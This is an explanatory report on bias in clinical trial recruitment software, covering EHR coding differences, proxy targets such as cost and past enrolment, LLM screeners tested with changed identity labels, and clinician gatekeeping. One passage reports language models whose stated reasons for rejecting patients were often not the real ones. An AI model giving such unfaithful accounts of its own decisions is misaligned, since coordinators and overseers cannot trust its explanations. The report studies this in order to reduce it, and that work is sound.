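Real hospitals differ by at least this much in what they record. In the data that Acitores Cortina and colleagues used to test completeness filters, 72% of patients at Columbia had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 41% at Cedars-Sinai. The order was reversed for outpatient visits, which were recorded for 41% of patients at Columbia and 73% at Cedars-Sinai. Differences between the two hospitals' patients may explain some of this, but a reversal that large suggests that the databases also store visits and diagnoses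 differently.

Hospitals don't agree on how to record missing data. *Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity* examined a national COVID-19 database of records from 6.5 million American patients. Thirty-one of the contributing institutions reported missing race in 29 different ways, most often as a zero. Software that recognises only a few of these will treat the others as real answers.

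### What a broader query lets in

Adding codes and phrases until the query misses nobody also admits people who don't have the condition. Even a few of them can seriously distort a study's results, as Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) show in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*. They used a New York hospital's electronic records to repeat a 1997 study that had sorted pneumonia patients into five classes of severity and reported the death rate in each.

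The first query looked for any sign of pneumonia, such as a diagnosis code or a mention in a discharge summary, plus X-ray evidence and at least one symptom. It found 18,715 cases of pneumonia contracted outside hospital. The death rates roughly followed the 1997 results, except that patients in the healthiest class died at almost twice the rate of those in the next class.

When the researchers read the records, they found that many of the patients did not have pneumonia. Some had had a cardiac arrest or a heart transplant. Others had pneumonia but were in the wrong class. When patients with severe pneumonia died in the emergency department, staff had spent little time writing down their symptoms, so the records made them look as if they had been healthy before they died.

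The query classified most cases correctly, but its errors were concentrated among people who died. If 1,000 mild cases include 5 deaths, the death rate is 0.5%. Adding 20 misfiled emergency deaths raises it to 2.5%, although they make up only 2% of the records. The effect is this large because the chance of being wrongly included was closely related to the outcome, which is the relationship the covariance in the earlier formula measures.

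The researchers then required a diagnosis code for pneumonia and, for inpatients, a discharge summary. This left 1,935 cases, about a tenth of the original number, and the death rates no longer differed significantly from those of 1997. However, the rate in the most severe class was somewhat lower than in the 1997 study, perhaps because the new rules had removed the sickest patients. Hripcsak and colleagues note that without the 1997 results it would have been hard to tell whether to trust either version. A recruiter choosing between a broad and a narrow query rarely has such a benchmark. Hripcsak and colleagues advise reading a sample of records by hand, starting with the extreme cases and those that most influence the result.

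### When a language model reads the notes

A language model can overcome many of these mismatches because it can treat "pancreatic cancer" and "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" as the same disease and detect a diagnosis that nobody coded. The adapted version of TrialGPT in *Translating evidence into practice* used only free-text progress notes. Among 149 patients, it found 9 of the 11 who were eligible for an Alzheimer's disease trial. The two it missed scored about 1.7, below the cut-off of 2. It also wrongly accepted two patients with Lewy body disease, another form of dementia.

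The model's decision then depends on how clinicians write. "Breathless after one flight of stairs, sleeps on three pillows" gives a model more evidence of heart failure than "stable, continue meds", even if the two patients are equally ill. If clinicians write less about some groups, or describe them in different terms, the model will have less evidence for those groups. How often this happens is uncertain. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* (Perets, Stagno and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 116 papers and listed clinicians' unconscious bias among six sources of bias in records, but most of the evidence concerned missing or badly labelled data.

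Wording can affect a model's decision even when the facts stay the same. Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Assisted Rheumatology Triage Changes With Referral Framing* by adding cues to referral notes and patient descriptions in 30 cases written by doctors, without changing the clinical information.

Language is another source of variation. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based clinical trial matching system in Chinese patients* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier matching systems were developed in English and had been studied only in Western countries. Current language models can read many languages, but a hospital that has checked its tool only on English notes doesn't know the tool's sensitivity on Spanish or Chinese ones. Even where all notes are in English, a patient who needs an interpreter may have a shorter history on file.

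### Changing only the patient's identity

Researchers can test whether a model treats groups differently by giving it the same case several times and changing only the patient's stated identity. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* did this with nine language models and 58 real trial protocols. For each protocol, the researchers wrote 15 patient descriptions, each in 34 versions, one with no identity label and 33 with labels for characteristics such as race, gender, income or homelessness. The models rated eligibility from 1 to 5.

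Most labels moved the eligibility score by less than 0.05 points. Only homelessness exceeded the 0.1 limit the researchers had set for a trivial difference, lowering the score by 0.12. But the models also rated how well each patient would adhere to the trial's demands and whether they had the resources to take part. Homelessness lowered those ratings by about 0.6 and 0.7.

The task set in the screening prompt therefore matters a great deal. A model told only to check criteria will barely react to most labels, while one told to pick "good candidates" may rate poorer patients lower. Some trial protocols also require this kind of judgement. *How exclusion criteria can hinder eligibility for lung cancer studies* (Kim, Dirks and colleagues, 2026) found that almost 30% of 1,134 lung cancer trials had subjective criteria, such as the investigator's opinion that a patient would be unable to comply.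 A site that passes these criteria to a language model is asking for the kind of rating that shifted most.

Other work also finds larger shifts where models have no fixed criteria to apply. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. With the clinical details unchanged, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others.

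Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*, added irrelevant labels to patient notes and scored how well models ranked suitable trials. A perfect top ten would score 100%. GPT-4 scored 71.4% without a label and between 71.0% and 74.1% with a race or sex label. Its scores varied more with social labels, from 70.3% for patients labelled unemployed to 85.7% for those labelled LGBT+. These scores measure ranking quality, so they don't show whether a patient would hear about fewer trials.

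Ji and colleagues also trained smaller models to ignore the labels. For Llama 3 8B, this nearly eliminated the differences between races, but the model's score for disabled patients fell from 79.1% to 59.9%, a drop that a check of race alone would have missed.

Neither of the trial-matching tests varied the patient's language. Both also kept the rest of the note identical, as such a test must, so they cannot detect harm caused by doctors writing different notes about different people.

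Reading a model's stated reasons is not a reliable substitute for testing it. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) edited rejected patients' records so that the language models' stated reasons no longer applied. The models often rejected the patients again. Even a model that had been told to list every change needed for eligibility reversed its verdict in only 57.7% of cases. Another language model checked the edits and may have missed some bad ones, but a coordinator still can't assume that a plausible reason for a rejection was the real one.

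### When the software is right and the criterion is uneven

The failures described so far come from misapplied criteria. A screener that applies every criterion correctly can still exclude more of one group, because a smaller share of that group meets the criteria. Kim and colleagues measured this by comparing the diagnoses of 4,096 lung cancer patients at one American hospital with the medical conditions that the 1,134 trials excluded.

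On average, a white patient's diagnoses ruled them out of about 36% of trials. The figure was about 11 percentage points higher for Black patients and 14 points higher for Asian American and Pacific Islander patients, making these groups about 1.3 and 1.4 times as likely as white patients to be excluded. Kim and colleagues describe them as 1.6 and 1.8 times more likely to be excluded, but those figures are odds ratios. The study found no clear difference for Latino patients, but it included only 72, too few to detect a gap smaller than about 16 points.

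Like a recruiter, the researchers had to translate eligibility criteria into diagnosis codes. They did this by matching the wording of the criteria, and acknowledge that exceptions such as "other than diabetes" were hard to handle. A trial that excludes only uncontrolled diabetes could therefore count as excluding everyone with diabetes. The results also depend on how one hospital codes its patients, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

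To detect this kind of skew, an auditor has to compare the software's list with everyone who has the disease, including people the protocol excludes. The two usual checks would miss it. Changing a patient's race label doesn't change their diagnoses, so the software makes the same decision. Sensitivity also looks perfect in every group, because it is measured only among people who meet the criteria, and the software finds all of them.

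Better software can correct errors in applying a criterion, but if the criterion itself affects groups unevenly, only the trial's designers can change it, and they need to know whether it protects anyone. Stanford University and the drug company Genentech built Trial Pathfinder to help them find out. The tool uses health records to select patients who would have met a trial's criteria, compares survival between treatments, and repeats the comparison with some of the criteria relaxed.

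*AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a study that used the records of 61,094 people with advanced lung cancer. Loosening the eligibility criteria doubled the number who qualified and brought in more women, older people and members of minorities. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, only 30% of patients who had received the treatments met the original criteria. With looser criteria, the hazard ratio, which compares death rates under the new treatment and the alternative, fell by 0.05, so the treatments looked slightly more effective in the wider group.

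The team also looked at 22 past cancer trials and found that strict and loose criteria led to about the same rate of withdrawals because of side effects. Some criteria seemed to have been copied from earlier protocols. These findings are a good reason to question many exclusions, but they don't prove that each one is unnecessary, because doctors had chosen who received which treatment in the simulated trials and may have given frail patients the new drugs only if they seemed likely to cope.

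Looser criteria could also make many more patients eligible without much changing the kind of patients who enrol. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* suggests that doctors may prefer to recruit younger patients with fewer other illnesses, whatever the criteria allow.

### One threshold, two normal ranges

Laboratory limits can also affect patient groups unevenly, but this is easier to fix. Many cancer trials require at least 1,500 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, per microlitre of blood, because a low count can signal a risk of infection. But about two-thirds of African Americans have a genetic variant called Duffy null, which keeps more of these cells in the spleen and fewer in the blood without raising the risk of infection. *A paradigm shift in neutrophil adverse event grading* (Merz, 2025) puts the lower end of the normal range at 1,200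 for people with the variant and 2,000 for other adults.

Hibbs, Aiken and colleagues (2024), in *Cancer Trial Eligibility and Therapy Modifications*, examined 289 late-stage trials for common cancers and found that 77% excluded people with neutrophil counts that are normal for Duffy-null adults, either through a numerical limit or a phrase such as "adequate hematologic function". Only 10% to 17% of Duffy-null people have counts below 1,500. Since about two-thirds of African Americans are Duffy-null, this implies that a limit of 1,500 would exclude roughly 7% to 11% of African Americans even when they are otherwise healthy.

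Hibbs and colleagues report that trial protocols have long made allowances for a similar variation, Gilbert syndrome, which alters levels of bilirubin, a substance doctors measure to check the liver. Gilbert syndrome affects mainly white people and is about as common in the United States as Duffy null. The researchers propose a separate limit of about 900 neutrophils for Duffy-null patients.

A general change to the US National Cancer Institute's scale for grading side effects may help sooner. The revised scale puts a count between 1,000 and 1,500 in the mildest grade. Trials were due to adopt it in January 2026, and Merz expects eligibility limits to fall to 1,000 or lower if trial designers keep tying them to the grades.

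Separate limits work only if the record shows who has the variant. Race is a poor guide because a third of African Americans don't have the variant. Birthplace is no better. *Systematic Duffy phenotyping reveals high prevalence of Duffy-null genotype among neutropenic patients* reports that 11% of the Duffy-null patients had been born in Spain. Software needs a blood test result to apply the right limit, and few patients will have one on file unless trial staff arrange the test.

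### The blank race field

To check a list for skew by race, you need to know the race of the people on it and of those left off. Race was unknown for 36% of patients at Cedars-Sinai and 60% at Columbia. Ethnicity, which American records usually store separately as Hispanic or not, was unknown for 49% and 73%, respectively.

Patients with no recorded race or ethnicity differ systematically from the rest. Acitores Cortina and colleagues found that the completeness filters removed more of them than of any group with a known race. In English emergency departments, *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* found that ethnicity was unknown in 15% of records, and more often for younger patients and those with fewer visits. The software is therefore most likely to miss the patients whom an auditor is least able to classify.

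The invented example below shows how this can hide a large gap. All 1,000 people are eligible.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | 700 | 300 |
| Race on file | 420 | 120 |
| Found, among those with race on file | 336 (80%) | 96 (80%) |
| Found, among those without | 168 of 280 (60%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| Found, overall | 504 (72%) | 150 (50%) |

An auditor who drops the unknowns will see a sensitivity of 80% in both groups and conclude that the screening is fair, when it actually finds 72% of the majority and 50% of the minority. Counting the unknowns as a separate group would at least show that the software finds fewer than half of them, 222 out of 460.

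A completed field may also be wrong. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared children's records with what their parents reported. Even after the researchers allowed for differences between the lists of options, as many as one child in five had the wrong race on file in one health system, and one in nine in the other two. Random errors like these tend to make groups look more alike than they are, which again makes a gap harder to see.

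Outside data can fill in some missing demographic details. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* linked the health records of 5.86 million patients to race and ethnicity data from the US Census Bureau. Few hospitals could arrange that for a single trial, but most could phone a sample of the patients with blank fields and ask them for the missing information.

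## Proxy targets such as cost, consent and past enrolment

A ranking model could put the wrong people at the top of its list even if every clinic kept complete records and coded them the same way. Its developers have to choose something for it to predict, but the database often lacks what they care about, such as how ill a patient is or whether she suits a trial. So they pick a proxy target, a quantity that is easy to record, such as what her care cost, whether she accepted an earlier invitation or whether she enrolled.

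### How an accurate model can choose badly

Developers fit a ranking model to past records, using the recorded value of the target as the label, then test it on records they had held back. For yes-or-no labels, they often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They may also check whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group.

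All these checks compare predictions with the label, so they can't detect a label that is a poor stand-in for what the developers care about. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year on each chronic illness of a patient in group A, but only $1,500 in group B, where people find it harder to get appointments. A model that predicts spending perfectly gives a score of $6,000 to both a group A patient with three illnesses and a group B patient with four. If the cut-off is $6,000, a group B patient with three illnesses is left out, although an equally ill group A patient gets in.

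In symbols, let R be the score, C the cost and H the number of illnesses. The model satisfies

E[C | R, group A] = E[C | R, group B]

for every score, and would pass a fairness check on costs. But E[H | R, group B] is higher than E[H | R, group A]. More data on costs would not help, because the model already predicts them without error. Hiding each patient's group from the model might not help either, since past bills and visits already reflect the difference in access.

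*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls this label bias and notes that it can also affect diagnoses, because people who get worse care are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses.

### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this pattern in commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The programmes offered dedicated nurses and more appointments to people with complex health needs. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

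The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital, together with the model's inputs, its target and the patients' later health. The model used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

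The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe illness in Black patients.

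The gap arose because Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' biases.

To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping healthier white patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the next pair were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The widely quoted 46.5% depends on knowing the patients' actual illnesses, which a working model would have to predict. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, and these are a better guide to what a developer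 could gain by changing the target. The Black share of the top 3% was 14.1% when the models predicted total cost and 26.7% when they predicted chronic conditions.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score.

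The care programme was meant to help the patients with the greatest needs, whereas a study usually needs a sample that resembles its target population. We therefore can't use the 46.5% to estimate how many Black patients a trial would gain by changing its software. But the same mechanism would apply if a recruiter used a cost score to find "high-risk" patients for a trial. Too few Black patients would get invitations, and those who did would be sicker than white patients with the same score. Comparing the two groups within the trial could then also be misleading.

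### Predicting who will say yes

One convenient target for recruiters is willingness to take part, since site staff with little time would rather approach people who will accept.

ResearchMatch is an American online registry whose members volunteer to hear about studies. Vazquez, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2020), in *Using supervised machine learning classifiers to estimate likelihood of participating*, trained models on 841,377 of the registry's past invitations to predict whether a member will express interest. The best model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.81 and was right 75% of the time. The AUC is the more useful figure because only about a fifth of the people contacted were interested in a 2012 assessment of the registry, and at that rate a model that always predicted "no" would be right 80% of the time.

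The inputs with the most weight included age, home state, willingness to travel, how the person had heard of ResearchMatch, and race. Some of these reflect obstacles that a recruiter could remove. If people in one state tend to decline because the study centre is too far away, a recruiter could pay for their travel, but a ranking by willingness to take part would move them down the list.

Another weakness of the label is that Vazquez and colleagues counted a missing reply as a "no". They first checked that these cases resembled the actual refusals, but acknowledge that some people may simply have changed their email address. This matters more when few people reply. *Transforming research recruitment* reports that only about 20% of 23,700 patients invited to studies replied at all, even to decline. The odds of a reply were 1.7 times as high for white patients as for the comparison group, and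 2.2 times as high for patients with at least five medical visits a year as for those with one or none. A model that treats silence as refusal would therefore favour patients who visit often, who already have an advantage because their records are fuller.

Staff can get a cleaner label by asking people directly. Ni, Beck, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Will they participate?*, used the responses of 3,345 patients invited to 18 trials at a children's emergency department. Cincinnati Children's (2016), the hospital where they worked, reports that they labelled each acceptance +1 and each refusal −1, and gave their model demographic, socioeconomic and clinical data. These labels record real answers, but only from people staff had chosen to approach.

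The social groups most willing to take part can differ from study to study. *Patient Engagement and Attitudes Toward Using the Electronic Medical Record*, which modelled who in a group of 54,269 people would answer a research survey, found lower participation among Hispanic and African American people and those on Medicaid, the US insurance scheme for people with low incomes. In *The IGNITE trial*, by contrast, consent depended mainly on age, gender and how people had heard of the trial, and race and ethnicity had too little influence to include in the model. *Improving Recruitment Into Research Studies via Electronically Collected Patient-Entered Data* (Katzan, 2025) found that Cleveland Clinic patients interested in a research registry were older, in worse health and more likely to have social needs such as trouble paying bills. A model that predicts willingness can therefore skew a sample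 towards either better-off or worse-off people, and a site has to check which.

### Predicting who will enrol

Past enrolment is even easier to record than willingness, because every trial keeps a list of its participants. It also has more causes, since people enrol only if staff notice them, tell them about a trial and find them eligible, and they then accept. A model trained on past enrolment learns the combined effect of these steps, including any unfairness in them, much as a hiring model trained on current employees learns whom the company used to hire.

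In *Predicting therapeutic clinical trial enrollment for adult patients*, Mehari, Warrier and colleagues (2025) modelled trial enrolment among people with glioma, a type of brain tumour. They trained neural networks on data from 1,042 patients treated in San Francisco between 1997 and 2017, and tested them on 230 patients at three other centres. They built separate models for all patients, for women and for minority patients.

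The models were about equally accurate for each group, with AUCs at the other centres of 0.82 for the full model and 0.83 for both women and minority patients. For patients as a whole, the most influential inputs were medical, such as how well patients could manage daily activities, whether they had received chemotherapy, and where the tumour was. But for minority patients, insurance and occupation had the most influence, and employment also ranked high. Patients with private insurance, a job and a more skilled occupation had higher predicted chances of enrolling.

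The evidence for this ranking is limited. The San Francisco data included only 151 minority patients, and occupation was unknown for 64% of all patients there. But when the researchers pooled minority patients from all four centres, occupation, insurance and employment again ranked highest.

The label also reflects whether doctors discussed trials with patients, and how many they discussed. In San Francisco, 33.6% of all patients enrolled, compared with 27.2% of minority patients. But 414 of the 1,042 patients had no recorded discussion of a trial with a doctor. If everyone who enrolled had such a discussion, about 60% of the patients labelled "not enrolled" had no record of being asked. Among patients who did discuss trials, minority patients discussed an average of 1.49 and other patients 1.81. The average was 1.25 for patients who preferred a language other than English and 1.78 for English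 speakers. Patients who discussed two trials had roughly twice the odds of enrolling as those who discussed one.

A model trained on these data may therefore give a patient a low score partly because doctors offered fewer trials to people like her. Mehari and colleagues warn that using the scores to target likely participants without removing the barriers could worsen under-representation. Their online tool estimates a patient's chance of enrolling and suggests ways to raise it.

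Past participants can also serve as examples of eligibility. Köpcke, Lubgan and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating predictive modeling algorithms to assess patient eligibility for clinical trials*, tested this at a hospital in Erlangen, Germany. They trained models to separate each trial's participants from the department's other patients, using only age, sex, and diagnosis and procedure codes. This avoids translating each trial's criteria into a query, which requires coding decisions that make queries fragile. The best models reached AUCs of 0.81, 0.96 and 0.99 on three trials after training on about 200 patients each.

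In this test, eligible patients who had refused or whom staff had overlooked counted as ineligible. The models also learned patterns that were not in the protocol. For a study of surgical patients, liver surgery was strongly associated with inclusion, although no criterion mentioned it. This association was harmless and arose because the study had excluded several other kinds of surgery. But if staff had tended to overlook patients who needed an interpreter, the model could have learned that pattern too, from codes that are more common among those patients.

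The high AUCs offer little reassurance on this point. In the trial with the AUC of 0.99, participants made up only 1.6% of patients, so the 164 patients needed for training would have included about three participants. Three may be enough to train a model to distinguish people with rectal cancer from a department's other patients, but not to learn how eligible patients differ from one another.

### What 100 invitations achieve

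The case for predicting willingness or enrolment is that inviting people who don't want to take part wastes staff time and bothers them. A simple example shows the size of the saving and its drawback. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 eligible people, 30% of group A and 15% of group B would accept an invitation, and the site can send 100 invitations. The model predicts both rates correctly but can't tell who within each group would accept. Everyone who accepts enrols.

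| How the site uses 100 invitations | Invited from A | Invited from B | Enrolled from A | Enrolled from B | Total enrolled | Share from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted acceptance | 100 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| At random | 50 | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 33% |
| Enough to enrol equal numbers | 33 | 67 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |

Ranking by acceptance enrols about 30 people, all from group A. Inviting at random enrols about 22, a third of them from group B. To enrol 30 people by inviting at random, the site would need to send about 133 invitations instead of 100. If each invitation takes 20 minutes, the ranking saves 11 hours of work.

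But the trial then provides no information about group B. Suppose the treatment prevents 10 heart attacks per hundred people in group A and 4 in group B, for a true average of 7. The ranked sample gives an estimate of 10, random invitations give 8, and equal enrolment gives 7. Reweighting could not correct the estimate of 10, but it could correct the estimate of 8 if the people in each group who accept resemble those who refuse.

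Ranking people by willingness also helps less as recruitment gets harder, because it reduces the number of invitations only when more people are willing than the trial needs. If the trial needs 45 participants, the site has to invite all 200 people, whatever their order.

The example is deliberately extreme, because the model has no information beyond group membership. A model that can tell people apart within groups does better on both counts. Suppose 60 people in group A and 20 in group B each have a 40% chance of accepting. The chance is 15% for the rest of group A and 8.75% for the rest of group B, so the group averages are still 30% and 15%. Ranking now enrols 35 people, 8 of them from group B. Group B's share is therefore 23%, which is below the 33% from random invitations but far from zero. How much ranking reduces that share depends on whether the model predicts individual preferences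 or mostly relies on group traits, and the overall AUC doesn't show which.

Actual gains in yield can be small. Katzan tested three questions about attitudes to research, such as whether patients would consider joining a study that could help them. Of 1,077 patients, 25.8% were interested in the registry. The questions identified over 80% of the interested patients, but correctly ruled out only 24% to 31% of the others. At a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 28%, about 29% of the flagged patients would be interested, hardly more than the 25.8% among all patients. Katzan sensibly recommends using the answers to decide whom to contact first, but not to exclude anyone. However, if a site never reaches the end of its list, the patients ranked last are still excluded.

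Predicting eligibility is a better way to save effort, since it spares staff from assessing people who couldn't have joined. *Clinical Laboratory Parameter–Driven Machine Learning for Participant Selection in Bioequivalence Studies* used blood test results to predict which gastric cancer patients would be eligible, and cut the workload by 57% in a case study. Less work per participant doesn't necessarily mean a faster trial, though. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* randomised 20,707 patients to test whether sending alerts about suitable trials when software detected cancer growth would raise enrolment. Enrolment was 2.20% with the alerts and 2.03% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software predicted when patients might need a trial, not whether they would accept, so the result doesn't directly test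 willingness models, but it does show that better predictions need not lead to more participants.

### Why retraining confirms the first choice

A site sees only the answers of people it invited, so new results may not correct a model's errors in the way developers often hope. The model can learn P(accept | X, invited), where X is the information in the record, but the recruiter needs P(accept | X) for everyone. These are equal only if, among people with the same X, those the site invited were as likely to accept as the rest. If the site never invites some kinds of people, the model has no answers from them to learn from.

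Suppose the site once invited 20 people from group B and three accepted, so the model puts the group's acceptance rate at 15%. The site then hires an interpreter and offers evening appointments, which raises the true rate to 35%, above group A's 30%. The model still ranks group A first, so all 100 invitations go there and about 30 people accept. The estimate for group B stays at 15% because nobody in that group is invited. Anyone who compares predictions with results will conclude that the model works well, because the only prediction tested was the one for group A, and it was right.

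If the developers train on enrolment and label everyone else "not enrolled", the estimate gets worse. The 100 people in group B whom nobody invited now count as failures, so the group's apparent enrolment rate falls from 3 in 20 to 3 in 120, or 2.5%, and the next model will rank group B even lower.

The system that Köpcke and colleagues proposed for routine use could develop a similar loop. Staff would first assess patients by hand to train the model. The model would then propose candidates, and staff would record whether each one was eligible. The developers would retrain the model on these results while reducing the manual screening. As staff screened fewer patients by hand, they would find fewer of the eligible people whom the model had missed.

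To break the loop, a site has to keep collecting answers from people with low scores, for example by sending some invitations at random.

### Choosing a better target

Developers can compare several targets before choosing one. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same patients, changing only the target. The table covers the patients each model scored in the top 3%. It shows their share of the total for each outcome and the percentage of them who were Black.

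| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. A developer who looked only at predictive performance could defend any of the three, although the Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

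The software's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company then worked with the researchers to change the prediction target from future cost to an index that combined predicted health and cost. The inputs and training method stayed the same, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

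The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy, because it includes only what doctors have diagnosed. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, this number understates their needs too. The laboratory results were a useful second check, although patients who see a doctor less often also have fewer test results.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, offer a way to compare targets using little data. Their method, AEquity, trains a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and estimates how many records the network needs to learn the patterns in each group. If a target labels similar kinds of people as high-risk in both groups, the two estimates should be close.

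They tested the same three targets on 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white. When total cost defined who was high-risk, the numbers for Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4. When chronic conditions defined it, they found no clear difference. Among low-risk patients, some difference remained with every target. Developers can use the method to detect that a target means different things in different groups, but not to find out why. A target that was equally useless for everyone could also pass.

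Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes testing whether a finished model predicts something it shouldn't, such as race. The test first recalibrates the model's score for each outcome, then compares the prediction errors. To pass, the score has to predict every acceptable outcome better than it predicts race:

average error for race > average error for each acceptable outcome

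On university admissions data, the model passed the test for gender, but the result for race was inconclusive. Coston stresses that this doesn't prove the model is predicting race. The willingness model in the 100-invitation example would clearly fail if group membership were the thing it shouldn't predict, because its score of 30% or 15% identifies a person's group without error but predicts much less accurately whether that person will accept.

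The most defensible target for recruitment is usually eligibility, as judged by staff who have read the file. Predicted willingness can then guide how recruiters approach people instead of whom they approach. Vazquez and colleagues suggest that recruiters could get a more representative sample by directing extra effort at people who seem unlikely to take part. Ni told Clinical Research News, in *Personalized Trials* (2016), that when a patient is eligible for several trials, the software could help researchers pick the one that best fits the patient's preferences and background.

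Labelling patients by eligibility takes more staff time than using a list of past participants, because staff have to read patients' files, including those the current software rejects. Callies and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 50 minutes per file for manual review, at which rate labelling 200 patients would take about 167 hours. Where few patients are eligible, a random sample of 200 would include only a handful who are, so staff would need to read many more files to tell whether the model works equally well in smaller groups.

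## Who is contacted and who answers

A study's sample can be skewed even if the site trains its software on eligibility and every group appears on the shortlist in the right proportion. This can happen if clinicians approve names from some groups more often than others, or if groups differ in how often they see the invitation, reply and consent.

### Who approves the names

At many hospitals, researchers are not allowed to contact a patient they don't know, even if her records show that she is eligible. *Engaging patients throughout the health system* (McHugh, Swamy and Hernandez, 2019) compared the recruitment rules of 20 American institutions whose medical schools receive the most federal research funding. Twelve advised against such "cold calls", though eight of those allowed exceptions. The paper also cites a survey of more than 60 institutions, 53% of which required the patient's own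 doctor or clinic to introduce a study if researchers had found her through her records.

These rules protect privacy, but they also give a busy doctor a veto that the patient never learns about. *The use of electronic health records for recruitment in clinical trials* (O'Brien, Raman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 446 sites in an international diabetes trial. About half searched electronic records for participants, and the survey asked those sites why people they had found did not enrol. Some 70% said refusals played at least a moderate part, 46% said the same of doctors judging a patient inappropriate, 36% of patients being under another doctor's care, and 31% of patients having no upcoming appointment. These figures are based on staff impressions, not counts of patients. The last two reasons would mostly affect people who get their care elsewhere or rarely see a doctor, who already tend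 to have thin records.

Doctors also apply criteria that aren't in the protocol. In a small dementia trial reported in *Implementing advance care planning in early dementia care*, they excluded about half of the patients screened, apparently by adding unwritten requirements. *Understanding the perspectives of recruiters is key to improving randomised controlled trial enrolment*, a review of interview studies, describes recruiters who were comfortable approaching patients who clearly met the eligibility criteria but hesitated over borderline cases. *There's not enough studies* cites interviews in which some cancer research staff considered minority patients poor candidates because they expected these patients to break the protocol or need longer explanations.

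A doctor who does mention research still chooses how many trials to bring up. Mehari and colleagues found that doctors in the San Francisco brain tumour data discussed fewer trials with women than with men, an average of 1.61 compared with 1.89. The doctors also discussed fewer with minority patients and with patients who preferred a language other than English. The researchers could count only the conversations that doctors had written down. They also didn't know how many trials were open to each patient, so some of these gaps may reflect a lack of suitable trials.

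The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Clinical Trial Discussion and Participation in a Breast Cancer Cohort* (Chen, Freeman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,150 patients at a Chicago hospital. Of the Black patients, 46.4% recalled discussing a trial, compared with 36.9% of the white patients. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the type and stage of cancer and for social circumstances. The percentages are rough because patients were often recalling conversations from years earlier, but a site can't assume that its own doctors favour white patients.

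### The Siteman trial

Messaging patients directly avoids the doctor's veto. In *Impact of Financial Incentives on Electronic Health Record–Driven Recruitment of Underrepresented Communities*, Ping, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested how evenly patients at the Siteman Cancer Center in St. Louis respond to such a message. Patients there can read their records and messages through an online portal.

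The researchers identified 5,302 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or prostate cancer who had a portal account and had recently seen a cancer specialist. From these they drew 600 non-Hispanic white patients at random and 600 from all other racial and ethnic groups, including 456 Black patients. All 1,200 received an invitation to a fictitious survey called "The Social Aspects of Cancer Care". A random third of the messages offered $20 for taking part. Patients had 14 days to click a button marked "I'm interested", after which the researchers told them the truth and paid them $20, whatever their message had offered.

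| Group | Opened the message | Expressed interest |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 patients | 39.3% | 13.3% |
| Non-Hispanic white | – | 18% |
| Black | – | 7% |
| Other or unknown | – | 12.5% |
| Under 65 | 47.9% | 17.1% |
| 65 and over | 33.9% | 10% |
| Offered $20 | – | 15% |
| Offered nothing | – | 12% |

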